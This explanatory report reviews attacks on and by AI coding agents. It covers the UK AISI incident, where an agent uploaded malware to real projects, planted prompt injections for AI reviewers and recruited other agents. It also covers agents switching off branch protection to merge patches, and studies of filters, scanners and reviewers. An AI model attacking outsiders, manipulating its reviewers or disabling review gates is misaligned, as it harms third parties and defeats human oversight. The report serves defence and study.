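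The agent targeted other AI systems too, leaving prompt injections where it expected coding assistants to read them. UK AISI's *Incident Report* also describes an agent that posted public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. In the messages, it explained how to reuse accounts and files it had left behind, and later agents found and used them.

AISI discovered all this on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped every run within about an hour. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, but says it was narrowly avoided in several cases, because people's vigilance stopped attacks that a technical barrier might not have.

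### Nineteen actions in ten runs

AISI ran the challenge 122 times, using seven models and two simulated networks. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

These totals make the behaviour look more widespread than it was, because most of the actions came from one agent's long campaign. Counting runs gives a fairer comparison. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35, or 3%. However, The Hacker News points out that AISI hasn't shown that it tested the two models under matching conditions. The runs also weren't fully independent, because some agents picked up accounts and files that others had left.

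The conditions were also unusually permissive. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so no agent broke out of its sandbox. It had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber activity, to measure what the models could do without them. The instructions didn't tell the agents to leave outsiders alone or to avoid deceiving people. AISI had assumed that a model with safety training wouldn't need those instructions.

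Some of the instructions also mistakenly prohibited the intended route to the solution, which left the agent with little or no chance of succeeding within the rules. XenoSpectrum reports that the agent tried the forbidden route anyway in 7 of the 10 Mythos 5 runs with this mistake. An impossible task may well make an agent more likely to break rules, but that can't be the whole explanation, because UK AISI saw unsanctioned behaviour in some runs where the agent had everything it needed.

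Anthropic examined the other eight Mythos 5 runs with unsanctioned actions. In six, the agent repeatedly guessed at the password of the computer running the evaluation. In five, it expected an AI system to review its code and tried to include instructions that would influence the review. A project that relies on an AI model to judge patches should therefore expect some malicious patches to contain instructions meant to influence that model.

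In a different test, Mythos 5 had already attacked a real target by uploading a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry from which Python programmers download software. By September, Anthropic had disclosed four incidents of this general kind, all in evaluations built by one outside partner. The partner had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. The AISI agents had not been told that they lacked internet access, so their mistake is harder to excuse.

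### A real maintainer or a simulated one?

In its notes, the agent called the people it was attacking "personas", as if AISI had invented them for the exercise. AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis on 23 October 2026, and both found the behaviour harder to excuse than a reasonable mistake about a confusing test would be. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) calls it "a serious failure of alignment". Alignment is the degree to which a model reliably acts as its developers and users intend.

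The institute's researchers tested the excuse directly in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so during long tasks the software around it periodically condenses the work so far into a summary, and the model continues from there. This process is called compaction. By editing the summary, the researchers could change what the model had apparently learned earlier in the task.

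The researchers took the record of the real attack up to the point where the agent was about to submit its malicious code. They replaced misleading words in the original summary, such as "persona" and "sim", with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the agent was on the real internet. They either let the model continue, with another program simulating the internet's responses, or stopped it and asked about the maintainer and the rules. For each model, they ran 25 continuations at each of nine levels of added information, 225 in total.

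With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it carried on with the task, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, even with all 16 additions. After the researchers added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs. "Continuing the attack" includes preparing to harm the maintainer as well as trying to, so the model didn't necessarily submit malicious code in each of these runs.

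Lack of information therefore can't explain the behaviour, because the model could give the right answer when asked but acted against it when it had a task to finish. Similarly, the agents in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* copied insecure code even though they could often recognise the same flaws when asked to review them.

Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in motivated reasoning, meaning that it reached the conclusions that allowed it to keep going. They listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, and every one supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. For example, the model often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the repository contained a file of instructions for Anthropic's coding assistant, although many human developers keep such a file. Another, circular argument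 was that a challenge must have a solution and the other routes looked blocked, so the maintainer must be part of the challenge. In some answers, the model treated the 2026 date as a sign that its surroundings were fake.

Simple incompetence explains the evidence less well, because Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, and random mistakes would sometimes have supported the opposite conclusion. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded finishing tasks so strongly that it favoured convenient conclusions, but they could not confirm this without access to the details of the training. They also relied heavily on the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect what drives the models' behaviour.

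Other models had the same problem as Mythos 5. Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol frequently continued the attack in situations where, if asked, they said it would harm real people. Opus 5.5 never continued it. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between what the models said and what they did in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, but little or none in the others.

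Motivated reasoning also makes an agent harder to supervise, because a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning will find a confident explanation of why the action is permitted. Anthropic found that, for this reason, its monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in one of the company's own incidents.

### Better training or better at spotting tests?

To test whether the incident was a fluke, the same researchers built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. In each, they gave the model a summary in which its earlier attempts had failed. They recorded how often it tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, such as the maintainer of an open-source project.

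| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
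| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Neither Opus 5.5 nor GPT-5.5 produced any attacks, but Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or against the rules, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it would be difficult. GPT-5.5 might therefore have attacked if it had been more capable or the target had been easier. The figure for Opus 4.8 may also be too low, because 153 of its 200 runs ended early when it reached the limit on how much text it could handle.

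AISI and Anthropic agree that Anthropic's newer models attack far less often than Mythos 5. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed. AISI's researchers say they can't separate that explanation from the possibility that the newer models have become better at recognising when someone is testing their behaviour. The newer Claude models considered that they might be in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs.

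The difference matters because a model that behaves well only when a situation looks like a test could still attack someone in ordinary use. The models' stated reasons can't settle the question, since a model that treated the situation as a test would probably also write that the attack was out of scope. Anthropic has an interest in the more flattering explanation, though that doesn't make it wrong. A convincing answer would need a test that the newer models can't distinguish from real work. METR, an independent AI evaluator, is due to review the incident itself.

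For GPT-6 Astra, 32% could instead be an overestimate. In 89% of its runs, it correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated, and it might be more careful on the real internet. But Mythos 5 also stated during the July incident that its targets were simulated, when they were real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to take harmful behaviour seriously even when the model states that nothing around it is real.

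None of these experiments involved ordinary repair work. An agent that has to fix a date format has no obvious reason to attack a stranger's project, and AISI said in August that it had no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. The more direct lesson for maintainers is that an agent can now write a working fix, hide malware in it and argue with reviewers for more than a day without human help. A person who wanted to do this to many projects would no longer need much patience.

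UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after the incident. By 1 October it had tightened internet controls and added live monitoring, and it could resume most of its testing, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

### Hijacked coding tools

People were behind the other events, and they went after the tools themselves.

In July 2025, an attacker inserted malicious instructions into the Visual Studio Code extension for Amazon Q, Amazon's AI coding assistant. Developers had installed the extension almost a million times. According to Amazon's security bulletin, the attacker used an overly permissive access token in the build system to add the instructions to the extension's public source code. Amazon then shipped them in an official release. The instructions told the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources,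 but according to the bulletin, a syntax error stopped the malicious code from running. Amazon revoked the credentials and released a clean version.

In this case, the attacker changed the software that gave the model its instructions, not the model itself, and Amazon distributed the change to every user who installed the update. The attack could have reached a huge number of users, but it was meant to be destructive, and victims would have noticed the damage quickly.

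The attack on Cline, another AI coding assistant, is closer to the experiments because it began with the text of an issue. Cline's developers used an AI agent to sort incoming GitHub issues. In February 2026, the security researcher Adnan Khan disclosed that anyone who could open an issue could use prompt injection to take control of the agent, and then reach the credentials Cline used to publish its software. Cline fixed the vulnerability, but one of the exposed publishing tokens still worked. On 17 February, somebody used it to release an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool.

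The altered version installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, on users' machines. It was available for about eight hours, and people downloaded it roughly 4,000 times. The direct damage seems to have been small because OpenClaw is a legitimate program, but whoever held the token could have sent those users something much worse.

The Cline case shows how harm during an agent's run can spread to the software that people install. It is much weaker evidence about adversarial issues of the SWEADV kind, because the hijacked agent was sorting reports, not repairing code, and the attack relied on prompt injection rather than a plausible request for a code change.

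A tool can also reach users in altered form through a marketplace. In October 2026, an altered version of Anthropic's Claude Code extension appeared in the marketplace for Cursor, an AI code editor. Developers who install an extension from a marketplace have to trust the marketplace as well as the company named on the extension.

The table compares the Amazon and Cline attacks with the AISI incident.

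| Event | Entry point | How far it got | Planting a flaw in code | Stealing secrets | Destroying data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q, July 2025 | The tool's release, through an access token | An official release, in which the malicious code failed to run | No; the attacker added destructive instructions to the tool's own source code | No | Yes |
| Cline, February 2026 | Issue text, then the tool's release | About 4,000 downloads | No; the release installed an unwanted program | Yes, a publishing token | No |
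| AISI test, July 2026 | A pull request to an unrelated project | The maintainer refused it | Yes, though it was malware and not a subtle flaw | Not the main aim | No |

Both attackers who targeted deployed tools used the tool to reach its users' machines directly, and neither aimed to make it write vulnerable code. The AISI incident was the only one in which an AI agent itself tried to put harmful code into a project, and nobody had hijacked that agent.

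### Why a successful attack might go unseen

The lack of a confirmed case offers limited reassurance, because all three attacks were conspicuous. Amazon's extension contained instructions to wipe computers, Cline's installed a program that users hadn't asked for, and the AISI agent argued in public with someone who had read its code. A small weakness inside a working bug fix would produce none of these signs.

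Even if somebody later found the flaw, it would probably look like an accident. Sajadi and colleagues found that human developers and repair agents both introduce flaws when nobody is attacking them. An investigator would have to trace the flaw to a patch and the patch to an issue, then show that the person who wrote the issue meant to cause harm. Intent would be hard to show because an honest but mistaken reporter could leave the same evidence.

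Vulnerability records are little help here, because a CVE entry describes the flaw and the affected versions but doesn't normally record whether a person or an AI agent wrote the faulty line, let alone what the agent had read. A project that logs its agents' sessions could check, but only if someone had a reason to look. Companies also run many repair agents in private repositories, where outsiders can't see the issues or the patches, and a company that found a planted flaw might fix it without telling anyone.

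Searches for misbehaving agents can miss this kind of attack too. When Anthropic looked for more incidents like its own four, it first scanned transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. This was a sensible way to find agents that had attacked outside systems, and it found no other case as serious. But an agent can remove a security check from the repository it is working on without connecting to anything, so the first scan might not flag it.

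Some simple arithmetic shows how little the silence proves. If each successful attack has a chance d of becoming publicly confirmed, independently of the others, then the chance that n attacks produce no confirmed case is

(1 − d)ⁿ

Nobody knows the value of d. If it were 50%, five successful attacks would all stay hidden only about 3% of the time. If it were 5%, even 20 successful attacks would all stay hidden about 36% of the time. The public record therefore makes a large wave of easily detected attacks unlikely, but it can't rule out a modest number of subtle ones.

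Another, more comforting explanation is that attackers have easier options. Someone who plants a flaw through a repair agent has to wait for a maintainer to merge the patch, for the project to release it and for a worthwhile target to install it. Any later change to the code might also remove the flaw by chance. The person who published the altered version of Cline needed only a working token, and the program was on users' machines within hours.

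## Do tests, code scanners and AI reviewers catch the planted flaws?

A flaw planted through a repair agent has to get past the project's automatic checks before anyone can exploit it. Two studies ran adversarial issues and the resulting patches through a series of these checks. In both, no single check caught more than about 60% of the attacks, and the best combinations missed between a quarter and a third. Some newer checks, especially those that run the patched program on many unusual inputs, have done better against the kinds of flaw they are suited to detect.

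### Fifty-one attacks, stage by stage

Przymus and colleagues tested their 51 adversarial issues against the projects' own test suites, CodeQL, Copilot's code review and filters that read the issue. They used the tools' default settings. Only two of the five projects had been using CodeQL, so the researchers turned it on for the other three.

| Type of issue | Issues | Flagged by the best filter | Patch clearly failed the tests | Flagged by CodeQL | Copilot comment touched on security | Filter or Copilot |
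|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated task | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Noise | 8 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| CI attack | 10 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Injection | 14 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 10 | 12 |
| CVE reversal | 14 | 6 | 7 | 0 | 8 | 9 |
| Total | 51 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 30 | 35 |

The last column shows the paper's main defence, which stopped 35 of the 51 attacks (69%). The breakdown in the paper's text adds up to only 33, but the rows of its results table support 35. Most of the attacks that got through only wasted time. Of the 38 harmful attacks, seven received neither a flag nor a security comment, and five of those seven reversed earlier security fixes.

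Copilot only commented on some of the patches counted as "stopped". Its comments don't block a patch, so a person had to read each comment, see why it mattered and reject the change.

### Screening the issue

An issue filter runs before the agent executes any code, so it can prevent harm during the repair as well as flaws in the patch. But it can only examine the text of the issue.

Filters built for AI safety did worst. Meta's PromptGuard, which is meant to detect prompt injection, flagged 3 of the 51 issues, and its successor flagged none. Neither of the two tested versions of Meta's LlamaGuard, which screens for harmful requests, flagged any. IBM's Granite Guardian flagged 5. These filters aren't designed to flag an ordinary-looking request for a code change.

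General-purpose models did better when the researchers asked them whether an issue looked suspicious. The best, o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, flagged 24 issues (47%).

Chen and colleagues had similar results with the issues from SWExploit. A ready-made detector of harmful content caught none of them, and a filter that measured how predictable the text was did worse than guessing. Having a model reword each issue before the agent read it barely helped. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, the share of patches containing the flaw fell from 77% to 75%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a judge, was right in 60% to 71% of cases.

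### What the accuracy figures mean

Accuracy is the share of all cases, harmful and harmless, that a check classifies correctly, so a filter that catches no attacks can still score well above zero. Chen and colleagues' harmful-content detector caught none but scored 50% to 52%, because about half of their cases were harmless and it let all of those through.

Researchers therefore often report a second score, F1. Let TP be the number of harmful cases that the check flags, FP the number of harmless cases it flags, and FN the number of harmful cases it misses. Then

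F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1 doesn't count harmless cases that the check correctly lets through, so a check that catches nothing has an F1 of 0. A high F1 requires catching most of the harmful cases without flagging many harmless ones.

Both scores depend on the mix of cases. Trad and colleagues don't state the mix behind their results for SWEADV, but anyone can work it out from the two scores. If A is the accuracy, then FP and FN together make up 1 − A of all cases, and rearranging the F1 formula gives

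share of all cases that are harmful and flagged = F1 × (1 − A) / (2 × (1 − F1))

The issue-screening scores are consistent with a test set of 750 adversarial issues and the 150 unaltered originals, or five harmful issues for every harmless one. The patch scores are consistent with about four harmful patches for every harmless one. A filter that flagged everything would therefore be 83% accurate on the issues and about 80% accurate on the patches.

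None of the checks reached those averages. That doesn't make them worse than flagging everything, because a project that rejected every issue would never repair anything. An accuracy of 62% would be slightly better than a coin toss with an equal mix of cases, but not with this one. The share of harmful cases each check caught is more useful than its accuracy, and the last column of the table gives this share, calculated from the published scores. The same calculation reproduces the catch rates that Trad and colleagues report directly for their two scanners, so the inferred mix is probably right.

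| Check on SWEADV | Average accuracy | Average F1 | Harmful cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model reads the issue, without guidance | 44.5% | 49.9% | about 34% |
| Model reads the issue, with guidance | 62.3% | 70.9% | about 55% |
| Static analysis of the patch | 39.4% | 37.0% | about 24% |
| Model reads the patch and the scanners' results | 55.4% | 61.8% | about 45% |
| Model reads the issue, the patch and the scanners' results | 65.9% | 72.4% | about 58% |
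| The same, best judge (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 75.8% | 82.3% | about 70% |
| Flagging everything | 83% (issues), 80% (patches) | 91% (issues), 89% (patches) | 100% |

The guidance listed warning signs, such as weakened validation and unsafe handling of user input. With it, the models caught just over half of the adversarial issues, up from about a third, and wrongly flagged at most a few percent of the honest ones.

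### How many alarms would be right?

Adversarial issues outnumber honest ones in SWEADV, but on a real project they would presumably be rare. If malicious issues make up a share p of all issues, and a filter catches a share c of them and wrongly flags a share f of honest ones, the chance that a flagged issue is malicious is

pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)

Nobody knows p, so suppose that 1 issue in 1,000 is malicious. Przymus and colleagues' best filter gives c = 47%. It also wrongly flagged three of 100 real issues from Requests, a popular Python library, which gives f = 3%. Out of 100,000 issues, the filter would then catch 47 of the 100 malicious ones and wrongly flag 2,997 of the 99,900 legitimate ones, so only about 1 flag in 65 would be correct.

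The estimate of three errors in 100 is rough and comes from a single project. The true rate could plausibly be below 1% or above 8%. If it were 5%, fewer than 1 in 100 flags would be correct.

When made to answer in a fixed format, o4-mini caught 18 attacks instead of 24 but flagged only one of the 100 honest issues. By the same arithmetic, about 1 in 30 of its flags would be correct. The researchers recommend this version and suspect that the one issue it flagged, a question about bypassing security, may not have been innocent. GPT-4.1-mini, answering in free text, caught 12 attacks and flagged 34 of the 100 honest issues.

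The harm from these false alarms depends on what happens to flagged issues. A project that receives 1,000 issues a year would get about 30 false alarms from the free-text version of o4-mini. That is a tolerable amount of extra reading if flagged issues simply go to a maintainer instead of the repair agent. If the project closes them automatically, it will reject about 30 honest reports a year to get an even chance of stopping one attacker.

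### The project's own tests

Twelve of Przymus and colleagues' 51 patches clearly failed the test suite. Four more increased the number of failing tests, but only within what the project tolerates, and 35 caused no new failures.

Tests worked best against CVE reversals, catching seven of 14. Developers who fix a vulnerability sometimes add a test for it, which would explain this result. The tests caught none of the ten CI attacks, in which running the tests causes the harm.

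Adding the tests to the best filter and Copilot would have stopped three more attacks, for a total of 38. Five of the 38 harmful attacks would still have got through.

Test suites also miss many ordinary mistakes. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) discusses an audit of 877 patches that three repair systems wrote for SWE-bench Verified, all of which had passed the benchmark's tests. When the auditors ran every test the developers had written, 68 of the patches turned out to be wrong.

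The auditors' tool, PatchDiff, also generated new tests to look for differences between each patch and the developers' own fix. It found suspicious differences in 260 patches, including 215 that the wider set of developer tests had not caught. But a difference isn't necessarily a fault. When people examined 77 of the suspicious patches, they judged 22 wrong and four correct, and couldn't decide about the other 51. Developers facing a new bug have no human fix to compare with, so they couldn't use this method unchanged.

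### Code scanners

CodeQL flagged none of the 51 patches. On SWEADV, two other scanners flagged some of the patches that passed the tests and contained the planted flaw. Semgrep flagged 31.6% to 39.6% of them, depending on the model that wrote the patch, and Bandit flagged 10.4% to 13.2%. The average in the table is therefore lower than the rate a project could get by choosing Semgrep.

Semgrep was best at detecting flaws that run system commands or load data unsafely, because the code usually calls a recognisable function. It was worse at detecting unsafe file locations and denial of service, where the danger depends on how the surrounding program uses the code. Reversals are even harder to detect because the patch removes a protection and may leave no dangerous line for a rule to match.

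A scanner can be very good at catching planted flaws when its rules fit the attack. Chen and colleagues used Bandit to decide whether SWExploit had succeeded, so a project that ran Bandit and investigated every warning should have found the flaws they counted as successes. Their success rates therefore apply to projects that don't use such a scanner or that ignore some of its warnings.

### AI reviewers

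Copilot raised a security concern about 30 of the 51 patches (59%), more than any other single check. It commented on all ten CI attacks but only eight of the 14 reversals.

Most of the concerns were easy to overlook. Copilot displayed a security comment prominently for only one patch, and for 17 it put the concern in a low-confidence section that the user had to open. The results table also lists 15 patches with security comments attached to files. The paper's text gives 27, which seems to be the number of patches with file comments of any kind. Przymus and colleagues recommend making these warnings more visible. They report false-alarm rates only for the issue filters, so it's unclear how often Copilot raises similar concerns about honest patches.

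The model judges in the SWEADV study caught about 45% of harmful patches when they had the patch and the scanners' results. Adding the issue raised this to about 58%, since the judges could then check whether the patch did more than the bug required. This check is of limited help when the issue is adversarial, because the patch then matches a request for dangerous code.

Trad and colleagues sampled 600 cases that the judges with all this information had missed, and used GPT-5.4 to sort them by the judge's explanation. In 359 cases, the judge had accepted the harmful code as part of an ordinary bug fix or feature. In 161, it had looked for an explicit statement of bad intent. The sample included equal numbers from every combination of judge, repair model and attack, so the proportions could differ in a real project.

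With all the information available, the judges' average accuracy ranged from 54.6% for GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to 75.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the average across judges understates what a project could achieve with a good model. Claude Sonnet 4.6's performance also varied by attack. It was right 98.1% of the time on the rerun of SWExploit, which had a roughly equal mix of harmful and harmless patches, but it missed about 30% of the harmful patches on SWEADV.

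### Rejecting a patch for the wrong reason

A reviewer can block a malicious patch without finding its flaw. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a pull request that let users of one project reach another project's data. An AI reviewer blocked it but reported a different problem, in how the program displayed secrets. A developer who fixed only that problem would have left the access flaw in place.

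The researchers built a benchmark of 89 malicious pull requests, each with a written description of the flaw a correct review should identify, and 50 harmless ones. They tested CodeRabbit, a widely used commercial AI reviewer, on 31 of the malicious requests. It blocked 24 but identified the flaw in only 16. Most of this gap came from the 14 requests that omitted a necessary check, of which CodeRabbit blocked nine but correctly explained only three.

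Their own reviewer, PRGuard, gathers related code from elsewhere in the repository, proposes a specific vulnerability and then checks it against the code in a separate step. Using the open-weight model DeepSeek v4-pro, it blocked 22 of the same 31 pull requests and identified the flaw in 22, but the two groups of 22 weren't identical. The comparison somewhat favours PRGuard, because an earlier run of it with GPT-5.5 had discovered the vulnerabilities in 12 of the 31 cases.

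A fairer test excludes those 12 cases and uses 63 other malicious pull requests. With DeepSeek v4-pro, PRGuard blocked 49 of them (78%) and wrongly blocked four of the 50 harmless ones. With GPT-5.5, it blocked 43 (68%) and wrongly blocked five. CodeQL's extended security rules applied to 21 of the 31 earlier cases. The researchers ran the rules on those 21 and found none of the target flaws.

Thirty-seven of the 63 pull requests undid part of a real security fix, much like the CVE reversals. With DeepSeek v4-pro, PRGuard identified the flaw in all 37 and blocked 33. This looks much better than Copilot, which commented on eight of 14 reversals, but the two experiments used different code and PRGuard used newer models. The fixes also came from security advisories published in 2025, which the models may have seen in training.

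False alarms remain a problem. If 1 pull request in 1,000 were malicious, and a reviewer caught 78% of those but wrongly blocked 8% of the rest, only about 1 in 100 of its blocks would be correct. The real false-alarm rate might be lower, because the harmless examples were all complete security fixes, which a security reviewer is more likely to flag than ordinary changes. Even a low rate would block many harmless changes on busy projects. GitHub's users were merging close to 130 million pull requests a month by August 2026.

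### What attacks and checks cost

Przymus and colleagues also worked out what each step cost in computing.

| Step | Average cost per issue |
|---|---|
| Writing an adversarial issue | $0.0003 |
| Screening an issue with the best filter | $0.0027 |
| Running the repair agent | $0.87 |

Screening costs about nine times as much as writing the attack, and a repair costs about 3,000 times as much. The researchers conclude that the economics favour attackers. This is true of flooding a project with worthless issues, where 1,000 issues would cost the attacker about 30 cents and the project about $870 in repairs.

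It is a weaker argument against screening. Checking those 1,000 issues would cost less than $3, and a filter that stopped 47% of them would save about $410. Screening pays for itself if it prevents one unnecessary repair for every 325 issues. These figures leave out the larger cost, which is the time people spend on flagged issues and review comments. For the attacker, they include only the cost of running the model that writes the issue, not the attacker's time.

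### Checks that run the patch on new inputs

Fuzzing runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs, so it can reach cases that the developers' tests miss. Fuzzers normally look for crashes, but a hidden backdoor may not cause one.

*Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) adapts fuzzing to look for backdoors. Its tool, Lily, monitors system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system, such as to open a file or start another program. Lily first runs the new version of a program on inputs saved from fuzzing earlier versions and records which combinations of system calls are normal. It then fuzzes the new version for ten minutes. If an input produces a combination that is abnormal for the new version and absent when the old version receives the same input, Lily raises an alarm and points to the changed lines responsible.

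The researchers planted one backdoor in each of 13 open-source programs, including PHP and SQLite, and tested each altered program 20 times. Lily caught the backdoor in 233 of the 260 runs (90%). It raised a false alarm in 17 of 8,640 runs (0.2%) on 432 harmless changes, each also tested 20 times. If 1 change in 1,000 contained a backdoor of this kind, nearly 1 in 3 of Lily's alarms would be correct, compared with 1 in 65 of the issue filter's.

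For whole releases, which bundle many changes, Lily caught 83% of the backdoors and raised false alarms in 4.3% of runs. In one case, it narrowed 1,407 changed lines to seven.

These results are strong, but the backdoors Lily was tested on were easier to detect than many of SWEADV's flaws. They let an attacker run commands, read files or take control of an account, which tends to produce unusual system calls, while weak password hashing might not produce any. Lily also needs a harness, a small program that feeds generated inputs to the code, and existing harnesses reached only about 32% of the changed lines on average. The researchers found that an attacker who could tamper with Lily's saved inputs would lower its detection rate. They built a stricter mode to counter this, but it raises more false alarms.

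Fuzzing can also test whether a security patch works. The repair system in *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) accepts the first patch that compiles, withstands the original attack and passes the existing tests. None of these steps specifically tests for new flaws. *PatchBench* (2026) adds ten minutes of fuzzing to generate variants of the original attack and another ten to generate harmless inputs. The patched program must handle both safely, so the check can catch a patch that fixes one memory error and creates another.

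Another approach is to attack the program after a patch has been accepted. *P2Patch* (2026) uses an AI agent to do this and continues the repair if the attack succeeds. Across 101 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java programs, the agent got past an accepted patch in 41% of runs. The extra repair rounds raised the patches' main score on separate security tests from 0.781 to 0.847. However, the method looks for remnants of a known vulnerability, so it might miss an unrelated planted flaw.

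### Security tests and proofs

Projects could also write tests aimed at specific attacks. *AuraForge* (2026) describes a way to automate this for known vulnerabilities. One AI agent reads the public record of a vulnerability, without seeing the code, and states what an attacker must not be able to do. A second agent turns that statement into tests. The system keeps only newly added test files, so the second agent can't change the code it is testing.

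Such tests also need checking. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) found that many existing security tests only search the source code for certain words without running the program, so they can pass code that is still vulnerable. For the benchmark, an AI agent wrote new tests, and each security test had to fail on the vulnerable version and pass on the repaired one. The new tests met this and related conditions for 215 of 226 vulnerabilities. Five experts then reviewed them and corrected those that were too narrow.

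This kind of test would suit CVE reversals particularly well, because the public record already describes the vulnerability and a test that attacks the program would fail as soon as a patch removed the protection. Half of Przymus and colleagues' reversals got past the existing test suites, so better tests could catch more of them, but nobody in these studies tried the new tests on adversarial issues.

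New flaws are harder to test for because nobody has described them yet. The same difficulty limits formal verification, which uses a computer-checked proof to show that a program has a stated property for every possible input, including inputs no tester would try. A proof could rule out a whole class of flaw, such as reading outside a permitted folder. But somebody has to state the property first, and "this patch adds nothing that the maintainers wouldn't want" is very difficult to express in mathematics.

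## Does human review stop a bad patch?

A maintainer can judge whether the project wants a change at all, which tests and scanners can't do. People have stopped malicious patches this way, including the pull request that Claude Mythos 5 submitted in July. But nobody seems to have measured how often reviewers catch a flaw that an attacker planted through a repair agent, and agents now submit so many patches that many get little human attention.

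### How a project enforces review

On GitHub, a project sets up a review gate by protecting a branch, usually the main one. GitHub then refuses to merge a pull request into that branch until it meets the project's conditions. Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*, describes a typical set of conditions at a London startup. If h is the exact version of the code that would enter the branch, GitHub allows the merge only if there is an approval a for which

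account(a) ≠ author, and version(a) = h

and the required tests pass on h. The version matters because an author could otherwise get approval for a harmless patch and then add something to it. GitHub can cancel approvals automatically when new commits arrive, and a stricter option requires someone other than the person who pushed the latest change to approve it.

A project can also name owners for particular files and require an owner's approval for any change to them. For example, if a security engineer owns the login code, another colleague's approval isn't enough to change it. These rules cover only the branches the project has protected, and an administrator can suspend them.

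Whoever requests a patch from GitHub's cloud agent can't supply the required approval, but according to GitHub's documentation, this rule applies only in repositories that already require approvals. For other repositories, the documentation recommends a thorough review, but the rule doesn't enforce one.

GitHub also advises anyone who allows CI to run on the agent's changes to check the files that control CI especially carefully. Copilot's code reviews now include an opinion on whether the pull request is ready. If an administrator has let Copilot's approvals count, GitHub cancels them when new commits arrive, as it would a person's.

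### An approval from an account isn't always from a person

The condition above compares accounts, but an agent can use a person's account. Manji, the startup's technical lead, worked with two other engineers and ran many coding agents through his own GitHub login. Between 3 and 16 October 2026, 263 pull requests were merged into the main branch through people's accounts, and all of them met the condition. For 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval came from an agent using Manji's account.

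Some of those 71 merges may have been a human's decision. Manji made some merge decisions himself and left others to the agents, but he kept no record of which were which, and GitHub's records look the same in both cases. The same login could also change the branch protection. In the weeks before, agents had switched it off to merge particular patches and then switched it back on, mostly under a recorded emergency procedure.

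GitHub's rule about requesters wouldn't have prevented this problem, because it applies to GitHub's own agent. Manji proposes giving agents separate accounts, listing only people as file owners, requiring an owner's approval, and letting only people change the protection settings. The startup hadn't yet tried these measures. The 27% comes from one small company and may not be typical, but the same problem can occur wherever agents work through people's logins.

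### How well do people spot planted flaws?

*Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with 30 professional developers, 12 of whom worked mainly in cybersecurity. Ten were given programming tasks with an assistant that wrote code from a description, ten with one that completed lines as they typed, and ten with no assistant. The researchers had used the TrojanPuzzle method to poison the model behind both assistants so that it suggested insecure code for these tasks. The table shows how many developers in each group ended up with vulnerable code.

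| Part of the task | Assistant writes code from a description | Assistant completes lines | No assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing an encryption key | 100% | 80% | 44% |
| Choosing an encryption mode | 80% | 30% | 11% |
| Querying a database | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| Running a system command | 70% | 50% | 20% |

In the first group, 34 of the 40 results were vulnerable, and in 33 of those the developer had accepted the poisoned suggestion. The four security specialists in that group accepted it 11 times out of 16. On the database task, developers without an assistant did just as badly, so the poisoning may have made little difference there. The gaps between groups on the other tasks are large, although each group had only ten people.

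These developers were writing code rather than reviewing a patch, and reviewers might do better because their job is to look for faults. But the developers had only a few lines to check and knew exactly what the code was for, which a reviewer often has to work out.

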